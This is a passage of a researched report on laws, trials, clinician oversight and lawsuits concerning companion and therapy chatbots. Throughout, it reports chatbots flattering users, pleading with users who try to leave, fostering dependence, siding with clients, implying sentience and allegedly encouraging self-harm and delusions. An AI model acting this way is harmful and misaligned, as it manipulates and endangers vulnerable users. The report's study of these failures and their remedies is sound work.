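Neither bill appears on Orrick's list of chatbot laws in force or newly enacted in April 2026, which contains only state laws. When California's legislature passed SB 1119 at the end of August, Senator Padilla still described a federal "regulatory void" that the state had to fill. Even if Congress passed both bills as introduced, they would do little for dependent adults beyond requiring more notices. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could remove some of the few protections adults have, although the White House's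 outline for such a law would preserve state laws on child safety.

### Do notices, breaks and limits work?

None of the trials described in the previous section tested a notice, a break reminder or a daily limit. Washington's legislature asserted a risk of emotional dependency in its findings but cited no experiment on the remedies. The evidence is therefore indirect and supports some duties much better than others.

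The three-hour interval is hard to justify. In the MIT and OpenAI study, the heaviest user spent about 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, so neither a three-hour reminder nor China's two-hour one would have appeared, except very rarely. Some people in that study became lonelier and more dependent at levels of use that would rarely trigger a reminder under any of these laws. A reminder based on continuous use also misses anyone who talks for 40 minutes every night, which is more likely for someone with a job than a three-hour session.

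A reminder may still help people who slip into personal conversations without noticing, as several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants did. It is less useful to someone who knows how long she has been talking and has already tried to stop. People also often ignore frequent alerts, as the FDA's advisers heard.

Notices telling users that a chatbot is AI address a false belief that most companion users don't hold. Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations showed that the exceptions are serious, and a banner every three hours is unlikely to counter a chatbot that implies it is sentient. Washington and California address the source of the belief by restricting what chatbots say about themselves. Washington bans them from claiming to be human, and California bans them from telling children that they are conscious. Of these two rules, only Washington's protects adults, and it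 doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that admits to being AI but says it has feelings.

Notices that a chatbot is not human could also hurt lonely users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm chatbot made the end of a conversation sadder. Someone who writes at 2 a.m. because nobody else is awake may take "you are not talking to a human" as a reminder that she has no one. Under Washington's hourly notice rule, teenagers would see that message most often. The sadness might pass, or even push her to call a friend. A trial could test this by showing notices to some users at random, then measuring users' mood that night and their contact with other people over the following months.

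Time limits have somewhat better support from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but it tested two weeks without AI, which is a much larger change than a limit of two hours a day. California's daily limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager can use up two hours on one app and then open another company's app.

The evidence is strongest for banning apps from pleading with users or making them feel guilty when they try to leave. Research on companion apps found that these tactics increase engagement, so a ban would remove an effective tactic. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial gives similar support to a ban on flattery. No study has yet shown that removing either feature reduces dependence in people who are already dependent.

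Both findings come from experiments on adults or the general public, and they give no reason to think that adults are immune to these techniques. Yet Washington, Oregon and California restrict the techniques only for minors. Legislators may have assumed that adults can look after themselves, or may have wanted to avoid a free-speech challenge.

California's default against memory has the weakest support as a measure against dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had almost no effect on attachment. Another reason for the rule, suggested in the act, is that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as it draws on earlier conversations about risky topics. That might justify the default as protection against acute harm, but not against dependence.

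Crisis referrals also address acute harm. New York, California, Oregon and Washington require them, and all but New York also require companies to publish or report how many they made. A rise in that number could mean more users are in danger or the software has become better at detecting it. The number also doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

### Which adults the laws miss

The woman who opens the example app every night and no longer calls her sister is an adult, so the American rules on engagement techniques don't protect her. The notices she sees depend on where she lives and how the app works.

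New York counts the app as an AI companion only if it simulates a relationship and has all three features listed in the law, whether it is sold as a wellness coach (version A) or an AI therapist (version B). If it qualifies, the user sees one notice a night. Washington's definition is broader and should cover both versions, so from January she will see a notice each time she opens the app. In California and Oregon, she may see none, because she knows that the app is software.

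It is also unclear whether Oregon's law covers Version C, which a clinic supplies. The law excludes software that operates solely to support patient care "in a facility", but the clinic's client uses the app at home. Washington's law has no such exclusion.

California's children's law might incidentally protect an adult user. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. Once the company actually knows that a user is an adult, it can lift the time limits and other default settings for her, but the rules against flattery and encouraging reliance still apply. Most companies will probably avoid this by checking ages, or by barring children from the app, which frees them from most of the act.

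In China, all three versions would probably count as human-like services because they offer continuing emotional support. The company couldn't obstruct her when she wanted to leave, and it would have to show her a pop-up if it noticed that she had become dependent. If she were about to harm herself, it would have to contact her sister, provided she had named her sister as her emergency contact. It would not have to do so if she just stopped calling.

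## Does oversight by a clinician reduce dependence and other harms?

No trial seems to have tested whether a clinician's oversight makes people less dependent on a chatbot. Clinicians who read conversations do catch some dangerous ones and correct some bad replies. Dependence is harder to spot because each message can look harmless. Its signs are use that grows over months and things the person has given up for the chatbot, and few reviewers look for either.

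### What a clinician can see

A clinician who must approve each message can stop a dangerous reply before the client reads it. The clinician also has the full record of the conversations, so she could notice that the client writes every night. The delay while messages await approval may do more to reduce dependence than anything she notices, because constant availability is one plausible reason people come to rely on chatbots. The woman who opens the example app every night and no longer calls her sister would have to wait until the next morning for an answer. But she could also get an immediate answer from ChatGPT without the clinician knowing.

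When a clinician oversees a chatbot through alerts and sampled conversations, software chooses most of what she reads. It can alert her quickly to a suicidal message, but it might miss dependence. A client could have friendly conversations with the chatbot on forty nights without triggering an alert, and a reviewer who sampled one of them would see her talking sensibly about her day. Illinois bars licensed therapists from using this arrangement.

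A clinician who only prescribes or recommends a chatbot can judge beforehand whether it suits the client, but then relies on what the client tells her. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial in which a London health trust offered the Wysa chatbot to people waiting for talking therapy. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points on average both with the app and without it. Dropout was a bigger problem than overuse, as only 76 of the 625 invited patients entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out.

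| Harm | Clinician approves each message | Clinician gets alerts and reviews samples | Clinician only prescribes or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | Visible before the client reads it | Visible if software flags it or a sample includes it | Hidden unless the client reports it |
| Suicidal message | Visible, perhaps hours late | Visible quickly if software recognises it | Hidden |
| Use every night | Visible from the times of messages | Visible in the usage log, if anyone checks | Hidden |
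| Months of growing reliance | Visible if the same clinician reads throughout | Mostly hidden | Hidden until an appointment |
| Use of a second chatbot | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Losing touch with friends and family | Visible only if the client writes about it | Visible only if the client writes about it in a conversation that someone reads | May come up at an appointment |

A therapist could fill several of these gaps by asking the client about them. Reading transcripts isn't enough, because a client may never tell the chatbot that she has stopped seeing people.

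### The Therabot trial

The trial of Therabot, Dartmouth's therapy chatbot, had unusually close monitoring. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The team gave 106 people Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users to use it every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

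Therabot users' depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale after four weeks, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the gains lasted to week eight. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pooled ten studies of other chatbots, found a moderate benefit for depression but no effect on anxiety in the eight studies that measured it.

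Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the team, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Participants sent roughly 27,000 messages, or about 260 each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages.

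*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a human-in-the-loop approach. But staff had to correct replies, which suggests that participants had already read them. The trial probably had a human on the loop, who read everything after it was sent. The 13 corrections include only the bad replies that staff noticed.

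The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka's review, yet suicidal thoughts still came up. This is a good argument for monitoring. Grow Therapy's coach pauses the conversation in a crisis, but Therabot lets users keep talking while it attempts crisis intervention, according to Crisis Now. Therabot ran on Falcon and Llama 2, which are now old, so a newer system might need fewer corrections.

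The trial shows much less about reliance. Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms, engagement, satisfaction and the bond between user and chatbot, which people rated about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. They did not report whether people struggled to stop using Therabot or saw less of their friends. On average, participants used it on 24 days for a total of 6.2 hours, about 15 minutes per day of use, and the most frequent user opened it on 60 days. The trial summary gives these figures for a four-week period, but 60 days can't fit into four weeks. The figures must include at least some of the time without prompts, so they don't show how much people used the app when nobody reminded them.

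Many participants started conversations themselves, particularly late at night, according to ScienceBlog. This could be early dependence, or sensible use of an app that is available when therapists usually aren't. ScienceBlog also reports that nearly 75% were receiving no other treatment, so most had no therapist who might have noticed a change in their lives. Staff monitored everyone who used the app, so the trial has no unmonitored group for comparison and can't show what effect the monitoring had.

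### Grow Therapy's 352,649 conversations

Scult and colleagues describe the oversight of Grow Therapy's AI coach over ten months of use in everyday care. An AI model scored every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and clinicians reviewed a selection weighted towards safety events, low scores and unusually long conversations. Treating therapists can read their own clients' conversations, switch the coach off, and decide whether to restore access after the system has paused a conversation.

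The clinicians found problems that the software had missed or caused. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, so the company adjusted the system's thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in disputes with other people. It became more agreeable as a conversation went on, because its memory filled up with the client's version of events. The coach scored better after the company shortened that memory. A clinician approving one message at a time might well have missed this pattern, since each reply could seem kind enough on its own.

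Scult and colleagues don't give an error rate. Their main result is that reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. That ratio is little help in estimating how many bad conversations the software missed. Suppose the software flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers agree that 20 of those are poor. The fourfold difference means that 5% of the other 900, or 45 conversations, are poor too. More than two-thirds of the poor conversations would then be among the unflagged ones, which reviewers sample more lightly. The proportion depends on how many conversations the software flags, which the company hasn't published.

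The study also didn't measure dependence among clients. An AI evaluator scores simulated conversations on qualities that include "not encouraging dependence," but one published example suggests that this score may be a poor measure. A simulated client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach suggests distancing herself from the friend. The evaluator marks the coach down for flattery and for overstepping its role, but rates it "Good" for not encouraging dependence. Scult and colleagues stress that the example doesn't represent their system. Still, advice to distance herself from a friend could leave a client with fewer people to talk to and more reason to use the app.

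The study's signs of success have a similar weakness. According to the automated scores, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and 64.9% ended with the client more motivated or readier to act. Someone who relied on the coach every night might show the same gains each time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better just after talking with a warm chatbot, but their overall wellbeing didn't improve.

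Scult and colleagues also acknowledge that a client whose access is paused could turn to a general-purpose chatbot. They say that, in their experience, clients see the benefits of a supervised tool, but they offer no data. The clients most likely to switch are probably those who most want to keep talking to a chatbot.

### How much work is full review?

Reading all 352,649 conversations at an assumed five minutes each would take one person about 29,400 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work at 2,080 hours a year. To finish in the ten months, Grow Therapy would have needed about 17 full-time reviewers doing nothing else. At two minutes per conversation, the total falls to about 11,800 hours, but two minutes isn't long enough to think about a difficult conversation.

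The total looks more manageable when the treating therapists share it. More than half of the company's 25,000 clinicians have a client who uses the coach. If 12,500 of them shared the reading equally, each would have about 28 conversations over the ten months, or 14 minutes of reading a month. But the burden would be very uneven. A therapist with one client who wrote every night would spend two and a half hours a month reading that client's conversations. Those are also the conversations that most need reading, and somebody would have to pay for the therapist's time.

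Approving replies as clients write requires a reviewer to be present, and keeping one on duty day and night takes more than four full-time staff. Grow Therapy's coach averaged about 48 conversations an hour. At five minutes of review per conversation, that would keep four reviewers busy, and more in any hour when use was above average.

Staff on small projects can read every message. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes how seven mental health professionals divided up more than 150,000 messages over about six months. They read them at least once a month to find errors and awkward replies, without a formal scoring guide. Monthly reading is a good way to improve a chatbot, but reviewers could reach a person in crisis weeks late.

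Olisaeloka's review covered 21 generative chatbots, and most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people used them. Only two had a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what counted as one. This makes it hard to compare monitored and unmonitored chatbots, because researchers will find bad replies if they read every message but may report no problems if they read none.

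### Trials with and without clinicians

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course. In two of these groups, a language model drafted weekly feedback on patients' homework, and a psychologist reviewed every message before patients received it. Two other groups got feedback written by human therapists, and one got none. The sixth group waited for treatment. The researchers misled some participants about who had written their feedback.

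People who took the course improved far more than those who waited, but whether their feedback came from AI or a human made no detectable difference. Social anxiety scores were 1.15 points worse with AI feedback than with human feedback on a 68-point scale, with a plausible range from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. People who got feedback did no better than people who got none. Enrollment fell far short of the planned 480, and only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

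No group received AI feedback without a psychologist's review, but the trial comes close to testing that condition. The psychologist didn't change any messages, so her editing didn't contribute to any effect of the feedback. The trial provides little evidence about dependence, because messages arrived about once a week and nobody could chat at night.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Software flagged signs of acute distress in the Kai conversations, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student. Anxiety fell slightly in the Kai group and rose in the other two.

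The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, compared with 61 minutes for the least lonely. Students who sent more messages also had larger falls in anxiety. A clinician watching symptom scores would therefore see a lonely student's heavy use as good treatment, perhaps correctly. Shoshani and colleagues discuss the risk of over-reliance, but they didn't report whether students became less lonely or could easily stop. At the end of the study, 75.7% of students wanted to continue, which could reflect satisfaction or attachment.

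Combining the results of many trials doesn't show what clinicians add either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials and found that human assistance made almost no difference to symptoms. But only 4 of their 19 comparisons included human assistance, which could be as little as a person introducing the chatbot. They classed Therabot as having no human assistance, although staff had read all its conversations.

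### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

If a psychologist approves every message, the messages may need no correction, or she may have stopped checking them closely. The Swedish trial doesn't show which is true because it included no deliberate errors for her to catch. Studies in other branches of medicine have included such errors, with discouraging results.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

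Other studies point the same way:

- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice left them less accurate than they were with no AI at all.
- In a study cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.
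- *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong.

*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. Therapists might do better than radiologists because they know their clients and can tell when a reply doesn't suit them. But they might also do worse, because several replies to a sad message may be reasonable, whereas a mammogram has a right answer that someone can eventually check. Wrong replies can also be well written. Suhas and colleagues found that real and AI-generated trauma therapy dialogues were almost equally readable but differed in clinically important ways, such as how often the therapist checked the patient's distress. A reviewer who skimmed for tone would miss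 these differences.

Mistakes are also rare in practice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas Therabot's staff corrected a reply about once for every two thousand messages participants sent. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. This is their best argument against making clinicians review everything, but it also applies, less strongly, to the clinicians who review their own samples.

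### Can better alerts help?

Supporters of human review reply that poor design causes many of these failures. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* proposes that software present its output as a draft, require the clinician to confirm or edit anything clinically important, and provide a clear route for urgent cases. These ideas are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. Having the AI explain its reasoning is less promising, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

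Some evidence suggests that companies can improve alerts. After Grow Therapy adjusted its thresholds for panic symptoms, its system interrupted fewer conversations unnecessarily and, according to the company, still detected genuine concerns. The developers of another chatbot, Clare, chose to flag too many messages and have people sort them, which is safer only if staff can keep up. In the student pilot in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists received no alerts, which might mean that the chatbot was safe or that the alerts didn't work. A clinic could test the alerts by entering invented crises and counting how many reach a therapist.

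Better crisis alerts wouldn't detect dependence, because they are triggered by dangerous words. An alert for dependence would have to track how many nights a week a client writes, whether the conversations are getting longer, and whether the client has tried to stop. Companies already have most of this information. Grow Therapy reviews unusually long conversations more often, but a client who writes for 40 minutes every night might never have one. A monthly summary for the therapist would be cheap and much quicker to read than the transcripts. The therapist would still have to ask the client about the pattern, since nightly use could be a bad habit or exercises the therapist assigned.

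A clinician can also limit access directly. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers opened the chatbot only at scheduled session times. They did this to keep the treatment consistent, but it also removed the constant availability that may cause dependence. Germany's 90-day prescriptions for digital treatments limit access more loosely. Either approach would disadvantage people who most need help at night. Clients can also switch to another app when theirs is closed, so a therapist who sets such limits should ask where else they go for comfort.

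## Who is liable when AI support harms someone?

A licensing board may discipline a clinician who misses a warning in a transcript, but this doesn't compensate the client. For that, the client has to sue the clinician, the clinic or the company that made the software, and each kind of claim requires different proof. Clauses on human oversight matter in these suits because they identify someone who was supposed to monitor the AI. Courts have decided very few cases about AI support, so lawyers mostly rely on early rulings and older law on therapists and manufacturers.

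### Routes to compensation

A malpractice claim depends on a professional's relationship with a client. The client must prove that the therapist's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused an injury. With version C of the example app, which a clinic supplies between sessions, the failure might be giving the app to a client too ill for it, or never checking how they used it. Courts haven't settled how often a competent therapist would read a client's chatbot transcripts, so each side would hire experts to argue about it.

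An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require a professional relationship, but the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, with exceptions mainly for hospitals and therapists who had the person in their care. Suing a therapist over a client's suicide is therefore easier than suing a software company.

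Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Four of the first eight cases against OpenAI described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) use this theory, which lets plaintiffs rely on licensing laws in private suits. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

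Product liability is more attractive to plaintiffs because they don't have to prove carelessness. In most US states, a manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product injures someone. But the doctrine developed around physical goods, and companies argue that it doesn't cover chatbots because they are services.

Consumer law covers misleading claims, such as calling a chatbot an AI therapist, but a user who relies on such a claim may recover little more than her subscription fees. Some statutes, including several companion-chatbot laws, let users sue directly.

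The Illinois therapy act doesn't expressly let individuals sue, but a court could still infer that right. In *Corgan v. Muehling* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court let a patient sue an unregistered psychologist under a registration statute that didn't mention private suits. Illinois courts have since become more reluctant to infer a right to sue, but *Corgan* concerned nearly the same kind of law.

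### Oversight clauses as liability rules

The Illinois act lets a therapist use AI for support tasks only if she keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". This is a condition for using the software lawfully and doesn't create a claim for damages, but a client's lawyer would certainly quote it to a therapist who tried to blame the vendor. The responsibility for data use goes furthest, because it would apply even if a transcription company trained its model on recordings of her sessions and she had no way of knowing.

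The clause doesn't release the developer from liability, though it may help the developer in practice. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company in most states meets its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer could argue that the same principle covers software that reaches clients only through a therapist who has accepted full responsibility for it. If courts agreed, the client would lose one of her claims against the company, the claim for failure to warn.

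California's vetoed SB 903 would have divided responsibility differently, between licensees and their employers. Under the July text reproduced by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, licensees had to ensure that they and anyone they supervised used AI in a clinically appropriate way. An employer that required or authorised the software had to ensure that it was deployed lawfully and that licensees were directed to use it lawfully. This matches how clinics work, since a manager usually chooses the software and a therapist uses it. Because the employer's duty covered authorised software as well as required software, a clinic could not have escaped responsibility by making a tool optional.

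Under Utah's HB 452, a company can use a safety policy to defend itself against licensing charges. The same policy could help either side if an injured user sues for negligence. A company that kept its promises could offer the policy as evidence of reasonable care. If the company promised to respond to acute danger in real time but didn't, the user's lawyer could show the jury the policy as evidence against it. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise no more than the act requires.

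| Rule | Incentive for the clinician | Incentive for the clinic | Incentive for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, "full responsibility" | Check the output, or avoid AI | Weaker, since the clause names the professional | Weak, unless therapists insist on contracts that make it pay |
| California, SB 903 (vetoed) | Use the software properly and supervise trainees | Vet software before authorising it | Give clinics evidence that its software complies |
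| Utah, HB 452 | None added | None added | File a policy that it can keep |

Ordinary employment law reduces the effect on Illinois clinics, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. But a clinic that hires therapists as independent contractors may avoid that liability. A therapist in private practice is also unlikely to persuade a large software company to change its standard terms.

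Rhode Island's rule best matches responsibility with what a therapist can control, because it doesn't hold the professional responsible for the vendor's design or outputs. Clients must still prove any claim against the vendor under general law.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. She compared these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, she argued, an operator who takes the blame can protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

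One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the crew lost control within minutes. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the hardest moment. Many other accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

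A therapist who approves a chatbot's messages could be in the same position. Suppose she reads sixty drafts each evening, nearly all of them fine, and misses one that encourages a client to stop eating. The software company designed the model and knows its error rate, but the log records that she approved the message. Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, she may have come to trust the software too much. A jury would see the bad message but not the hundreds of good ones that made her less careful.

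Defenders of responsibility rules reply that naming who is responsible gives that person the power and the motive to refuse bad tools. If nobody is named, everyone involved can assume that somebody else has checked the tool. A psychologist who could lose her licence will question a vendor closely, and a clinic that can't find a psychologist willing to sign will look for a better product.

The reply is persuasive about choosing software, because a therapist can try a chatbot, read its safety data and reject it. It is much less persuasive about catching a rare bad chatbot message at nine in the evening. It also assumes that she is free to refuse the software, but an employee may not be if her clinic has already bought it. SB 903's employer clause would have dealt with part of this problem. No study seems to have measured whether such a rule has led therapists, in Illinois or elsewhere, to reject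 unsafe tools.

### The suits against Character.AI

The first major case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

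Conway also let the claims against Google proceed, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and took a substantial part in building its models into it. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Garcia also alleged that Google had learned from internal reports that an earlier model was defective, which could make it liable for aiding the harm.

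The component theory matters for mental health apps because many small companies build on a large company's model. An injured user who can't collect from the start-up may try to collect from the model's developer. Supplying a general model is probably not enough by itself to make the developer liable, since Garcia alleged much closer involvement.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. One of the others involved a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The companies didn't disclose the terms or admit liability, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit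 linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Since the bankruptcy, anyone with an unsettled claim against Character Technologies has to compete with its other unsecured creditors for whatever remains. Insurance may pay some claims, and claims against Google don't depend on Character Technologies' assets.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more cases, twelve of which a California court coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Five of the eight cases that The Volokh Conspiracy describes concern deaths. Two of the people who died were minors. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so age limits would not have covered them.

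By December 1, the coordinated group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints filed over two days in October, alongside the suits by state attorneys general. Four alleged personal harm and were expected to join the group, and the fifth was a proposed class action over children's data.

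One of the four lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical discussions unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

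Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, alleges that the product's design exploited users' vulnerabilities "to create dependency". Courts may learn more about dependence from these cases than from the suits over deaths, because these plaintiffs are alive to testify about how their use grew and what they gave up. The allegations are their lawyers' account, and OpenAI has yet to answer much of it at trial.

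OpenAI has so far defended itself mainly by disputing causation. In the case brought by Adam Raine's family, it argued that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). A crisis referral can therefore protect a company in court even when the user ignored it. But a plaintiff could use the same referrals to question why ChatGPT kept talking to him after recognising the danger so many times.

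Federal cases are also proceeding. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In May, the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI. Rinkerman reads the complaint as arguing that ChatGPT lacked a proper way to refer dangerous conversations to a human for assessment. If a jury accepted that argument, negligence law would push general-purpose chatbots towards having a human who monitors conversations and can step in, which no American therapy statute requires of them.

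None of these suits had produced a reported verdict by early December.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In the Garcia case, Judge Conway ruled that whether Character.AI is a product depends on the complaint. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and a federal court had earlier refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as one after a player stabbed someone. But Conway found that Character.AI is a product where the claim arises from defects in the app's design, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains. She relied partly on a Florida case about the Lyft app. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a wider shift among courts toward thinking of software as a product rather than a service.

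The distinction between expression and design could help someone harmed by dependence on a chatbot. A single cruel sentence looks like expression, while pleading with users when they try to leave, or flattering them in every conversation, looks more like a design choice the company could have made differently. But that person would still need to prove an injury, and increased loneliness is harder to prove than a death.

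California, where most of the OpenAI cases are, hasn't settled whether a chatbot is a product. The families argue that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces to the Raine complaint. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms aren't products under product liability law, but let negligence claims against them go ahead. That ruling doesn't bind Schulman, and a chatbot that writes its own replies differs from a platform that shows other people's posts.

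The plaintiffs could still win if the software isn't legally classified as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict is the closest precedent for holding a company liable for making software hard to stop using. An adult would have a harder case, since a jury may expect her to take more responsibility for her own habits.

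### What insurers cover

Malpractice insurance generally pays claims that arise from a therapist's professional services. Insurers wrote most therapists' policies without chatbots in mind, so the policies often don't mention AI. An ordinary policy would probably cover a claim that a therapist relied carelessly on an AI-written note. However, policies commonly exclude fines, knowingly unlawful acts and work outside the therapist's licence. An insurer could therefore dispute a claim against an Illinois psychologist who gave a client version C, because the state forbids doing so.

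Explicit AI exclusions have appeared mainly in business insurance. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One lets an insurer refuse general liability claims for bodily injury arising from the technology. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. These forms don't show how many insurers use them, but a clinic or start-up should check its policy before offering a chatbot to clients.

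Insurance can also work as a kind of regulation, because an insurer that has to pay for mistakes may ask a clinic how it handles alerts before agreeing to cover it. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer has no reason to ask, and an injured client has to rely on the defendant's own money.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but in the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 defines it as one, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An app released before then stays under the older rules, although the recitals treat a substantial update as a new release. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so each member state must write it into national law.

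The injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused their injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users, who may be unwell if the product is a therapy app.

Several provisions help claimants who can't inspect the software. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If a company failed to get a required medical device certification for its AI therapist, an injured user could therefore have a much easier claim against it.

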